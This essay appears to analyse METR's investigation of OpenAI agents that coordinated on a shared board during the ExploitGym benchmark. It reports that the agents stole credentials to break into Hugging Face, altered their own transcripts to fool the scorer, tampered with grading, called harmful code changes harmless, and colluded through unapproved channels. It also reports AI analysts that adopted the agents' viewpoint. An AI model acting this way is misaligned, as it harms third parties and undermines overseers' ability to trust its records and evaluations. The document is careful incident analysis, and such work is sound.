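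How the transcripts were chosen mattered as well as how many there were. OpenAI had picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which probably overrepresented agents attacking Hugging Face and underrepresented those working on the projects that led to the attack. The final set came mainly from a much simpler search for agents that had used the board, whatever they had done on it. METR had asked for something like this on 3 August but offered to go ahead without it, as long as its report described what was missing. OpenAI supplied the larger set only after the second draft had shown how large the gap was.

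One mistake that the larger set corrected was METR's reading of "PHASEONE", a word that often appeared in the agents' messages and reasoning. METR at first took it for a phase of one of the big projects, but on the third visit the investigators learned that it was an agent's name. The agent that started the board had called itself PHASEONE10841 after the program in its task, whose name included "PhaseOne". A successor with the same task had taken a similar name and become an important coordinator, and most of the references were to the successor.

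The two readings suggest different plans. An assignment for phase one implies a schedule with later phases, so the observer should look for phase two. An assignment from PHASEONE implies that one agent was giving orders, so the observer should look for that agent's transcript. METR had already received the full set of messages on the last day of its first visit, so more messages would not have settled the question. The investigators needed transcripts that showed which agent had written each message.

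### Stolen answers or clues about the scorer

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and secondarily to steal answers. To find out why agents joined, the investigators had Sol read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
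| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These figures support METR's conclusion only weakly, since almost as many agents mentioned solutions as mentioned the scorer. When Sol had to choose one main reason per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' attempts for about 30 per cent. The two categories also overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt might show how the scorer had responded to it. METR says it didn't have time to check the labels carefully.

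The agents' situation is better evidence. They had known how to produce the flags since the first night, so they had no need to steal them. A legitimate solution would still have been useful, but many agents were already confident that their task didn't have one. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. Of the benchmark's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

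Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to end their own runs, to send the others information about the scorer. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to do this after others urged it to sacrifice its run. Agents that were only trying to get answers would have had no reason to risk their runs.

Hugging Face would not have been able to see any of this. The agents downloaded private benchmark data, which one would expect whether they wanted solutions or clues about the scorer, so it's unclear from the downloads which they wanted. OpenAI had the board and the transcripts, but its first account appeared only a day after it linked its agents to the breach.

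More surprisingly, OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal the solutions, even though it came out on the same day as METR's report and drew on METR's work. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of the investigation. For many purposes the difference is small, since both reports describe agents trying to get a pass they hadn't earned, but it matters more for predicting what the agents would do next. Agents looking for the solutions would have stopped once they had them or found that Hugging Face didn't, while agents trying to learn how the scorer worked might have gone on to any other system with information about it.

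The phrase "the agents" is also a simplification. METR found that many of them had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something interesting to share. The agent that became the attack's leading coordinator reasoned that even the logs of failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had enough budget left to help others.

### A plan that depended on a false belief

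The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would include a model that read their transcripts. They thought this model would check whether an agent had obtained its flag through the intended vulnerability, and fail any agent that had first come across the flag another way. They called such an agent "poisoned". They had some basis for this belief, because they had been told in their instructions that other approaches would fail.

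As far as METR knows, OpenAI didn't run any such check. The agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the flags they had worked out on the first night.

An observer who knew how the scoring really worked, but not what the agents believed, would have had trouble explaining the attack. Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference formula shows how much trouble. Suppose that working out a flag and submitting it takes 2 steps, while passing by way of the attack takes 12. (These numbers are invented.) Under the real scoring rule the attack wastes 10 steps, so with $\beta = 1$ its likelihood is

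$$\frac{1}{1+e^{10}} \approx 0.00005.$$

Under the rule the agents believed applied, submitting the flag immediately would fail. If the best remaining way to pass without the attack took 15 steps, the cost difference would be $12 - 15 = -3$ and the likelihood about 0.95. An observer who used the real rule would reject the right explanation and look for another, perhaps a deliberate campaign against Hugging Face.

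Epistemic plan recognition, which models an agent's beliefs as well as its goals, was designed for this sort of case, but the observer still has to find out what the agent believes. Here the agents had written their beliefs down. In its handover notes to its successor, PHASEONE10841 wrote that the board could already produce flags but couldn't use them because the scorer was strict.

The same belief explains why agents tried to alter their own transcripts. An investigator who didn't know about it would suspect that they were hiding the attack from people. METR found that at least 20 per cent of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, and in the cases it saw, their stated reason was always to trick the automated scorer. It found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people, although a few agents gave innocent-sounding descriptions of harmful changes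 to Hugging Face's code.

The belief doesn't explain why the agents discussed cheating openly in their reasoning, which a scorer that read the transcripts would presumably see too. METR suggests that they may have learned in training not to worry about their reasoning being seen, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought. PHASEONE10841's successor also hoped that Hugging Face's servers might be hosting the programs that the agents had to attack, but METR couldn't discover why. The successor assigned other agents to look for a connection, and after they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

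### How far one agent was in charge

The successor joined the board about ten hours after it began and had a much larger budget than PHASEONE10841. It soon had agents working on three ways to deceive the scorer: swapping the program under attack for an easier one, altering transcripts, and interfering with the grading. It sent hundreds of assignments.

Judging by these numbers, it was important but not dominant. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active, falling from around 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent by 11 July. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received an assignment that came from it directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 per cent. Some agents may not have carried out the assignments they received, so the share whose work it directed may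 be lower.

The successor had even less to do with the attack on Hugging Face. PHASEONE10841 seems to have prompted the search for credentials, after it noticed a restricted dataset that it thought might be useful. Another agent found the credentials, and still others coordinated the break-in. Only a quarter of the agents that joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. An observer who treated the successor as the orchestrator and read only its transcript would have learned a lot about the attempts to fool the scorer but not much about the attack that grew out of them.

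Some of the direction came from rules the agents made up as they went along. An agent could claim ownership of a shared resource, ask others to hold off, or veto a proposal. One agent asked on the board whether it should use a hacked account to email a dataset's owner. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when there were none.

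Some agents volunteered to give up their own runs, which is evidence of a common objective because an agent that cared only about its own score would not do that. But many of these volunteers believed they were already poisoned and had almost no chance of passing, so they may not have thought they were giving up much.

Nobody has been able to test whether the attack would have happened without particular agents. It declined sharply on 12 July after its coordinators stopped running, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little that helped trick the scorer. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that single agents could not have, but the agents never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and some of their joint work may only have distracted them.

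### Altered transcripts

In at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent, at least one recorded command or result differs from what happened. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests in which an agent checked whether a method worked and then reacted to the result in its reasoning. METR didn't find any agent that had used the methods to hide a long series of actions.

That is good evidence that most of the record is sound, but an investigator would be least likely to notice the most successful alterations. The sweep also missed at least one alteration that METR knew about from elsewhere, so the true number is probably higher than 96. METR argues that if any agent had erased its traces completely, there should also be cases of intermediate severity, and it found none. The argument is reasonable if the agents improved their methods gradually and shared them on the board, as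 they did with the methods METR traced.

OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict this finding. It says that OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR, however, found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The passage in OpenAI's report is about the models' behavior in training, so it may refer to other runs or to a different set of logs. Anyone relying on the transcripts would be safer assuming that METR's finding holds.

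An investigator can limit the damage from a false transcript entry by checking it against records the agent can't easily change, such as what other agents read on the board or what Hugging Face's servers recorded. METR's tracing of messages provides some of this protection, because the board keeps a separate copy of what each agent posted. Agents tried to delete or edit messages there, but METR found no case in which one succeeded.

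### Analysts that took the agents' side

METR considers its heavy reliance on AI analysts a serious limitation. The analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often without highlighting the most important findings, and the investigators could check only part of this material. One analyst missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

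A subtler problem was that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as harmless. The analyst's account didn't clearly call this malicious and deceptive. When METR asked a second analyst to review the episode, it said the first might have overstated the concern, since the agent had approval from the other agents on the board. The agents had treated the board as an authority in the same way.

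METR worries that the analysts may have made the agents look less deceptive and better coordinated than they were. Exaggerated coordination matters more for reconstructing the overall plan, because it could make a loose crowd of agents with similar tasks look like an organisation. Counts, such as the number of agents that posted in the first three hours, are less prone to this bias than accounts of which agents led others.

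The AI analysts also ran on one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that they lied but isn't confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company could have usefully checked a sample of the transcripts if OpenAI had allowed it. Still, METR says that it could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI help. According to Vectra AI, Hugging Face also used language-model agents to go through its own log, rebuild the timeline, and separate real damage from decoy activity.

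### What the scope left out

OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the two agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, or what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report and allowed it to print only thirty passages of raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, the removals weren't important to its conclusions. It also admits that in some of its editing decisions it was trying not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again.

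The restriction on training leaves a gap in the explanation, because OpenAI's report describes a history that began in training before July. In May, an agent that lacked a file during a training run left a note in the same repository asking others to upload it, and over the following weeks such notes grew into an earlier message board. OpenAI had trained the internal model to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes the model generalised this to unapproved channels. In one training run, serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply over time. Without this history, the July records make it look as though PHASEONE10841 had an original idea and others quickly recognised its value.

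This history would explain why so many agents started using the July board as soon as they found it, even though no one had told them to work together. But it comes from OpenAI alone, and outsiders haven't been able to check it against the training records. As of early October 2026, no one seems to have published a second analysis of the July transcripts. The September study of the wiki posts can't confirm or refute METR's account of why the July agents attacked Hugging Face, because its authors believe the agents they studied were a separate swarm.
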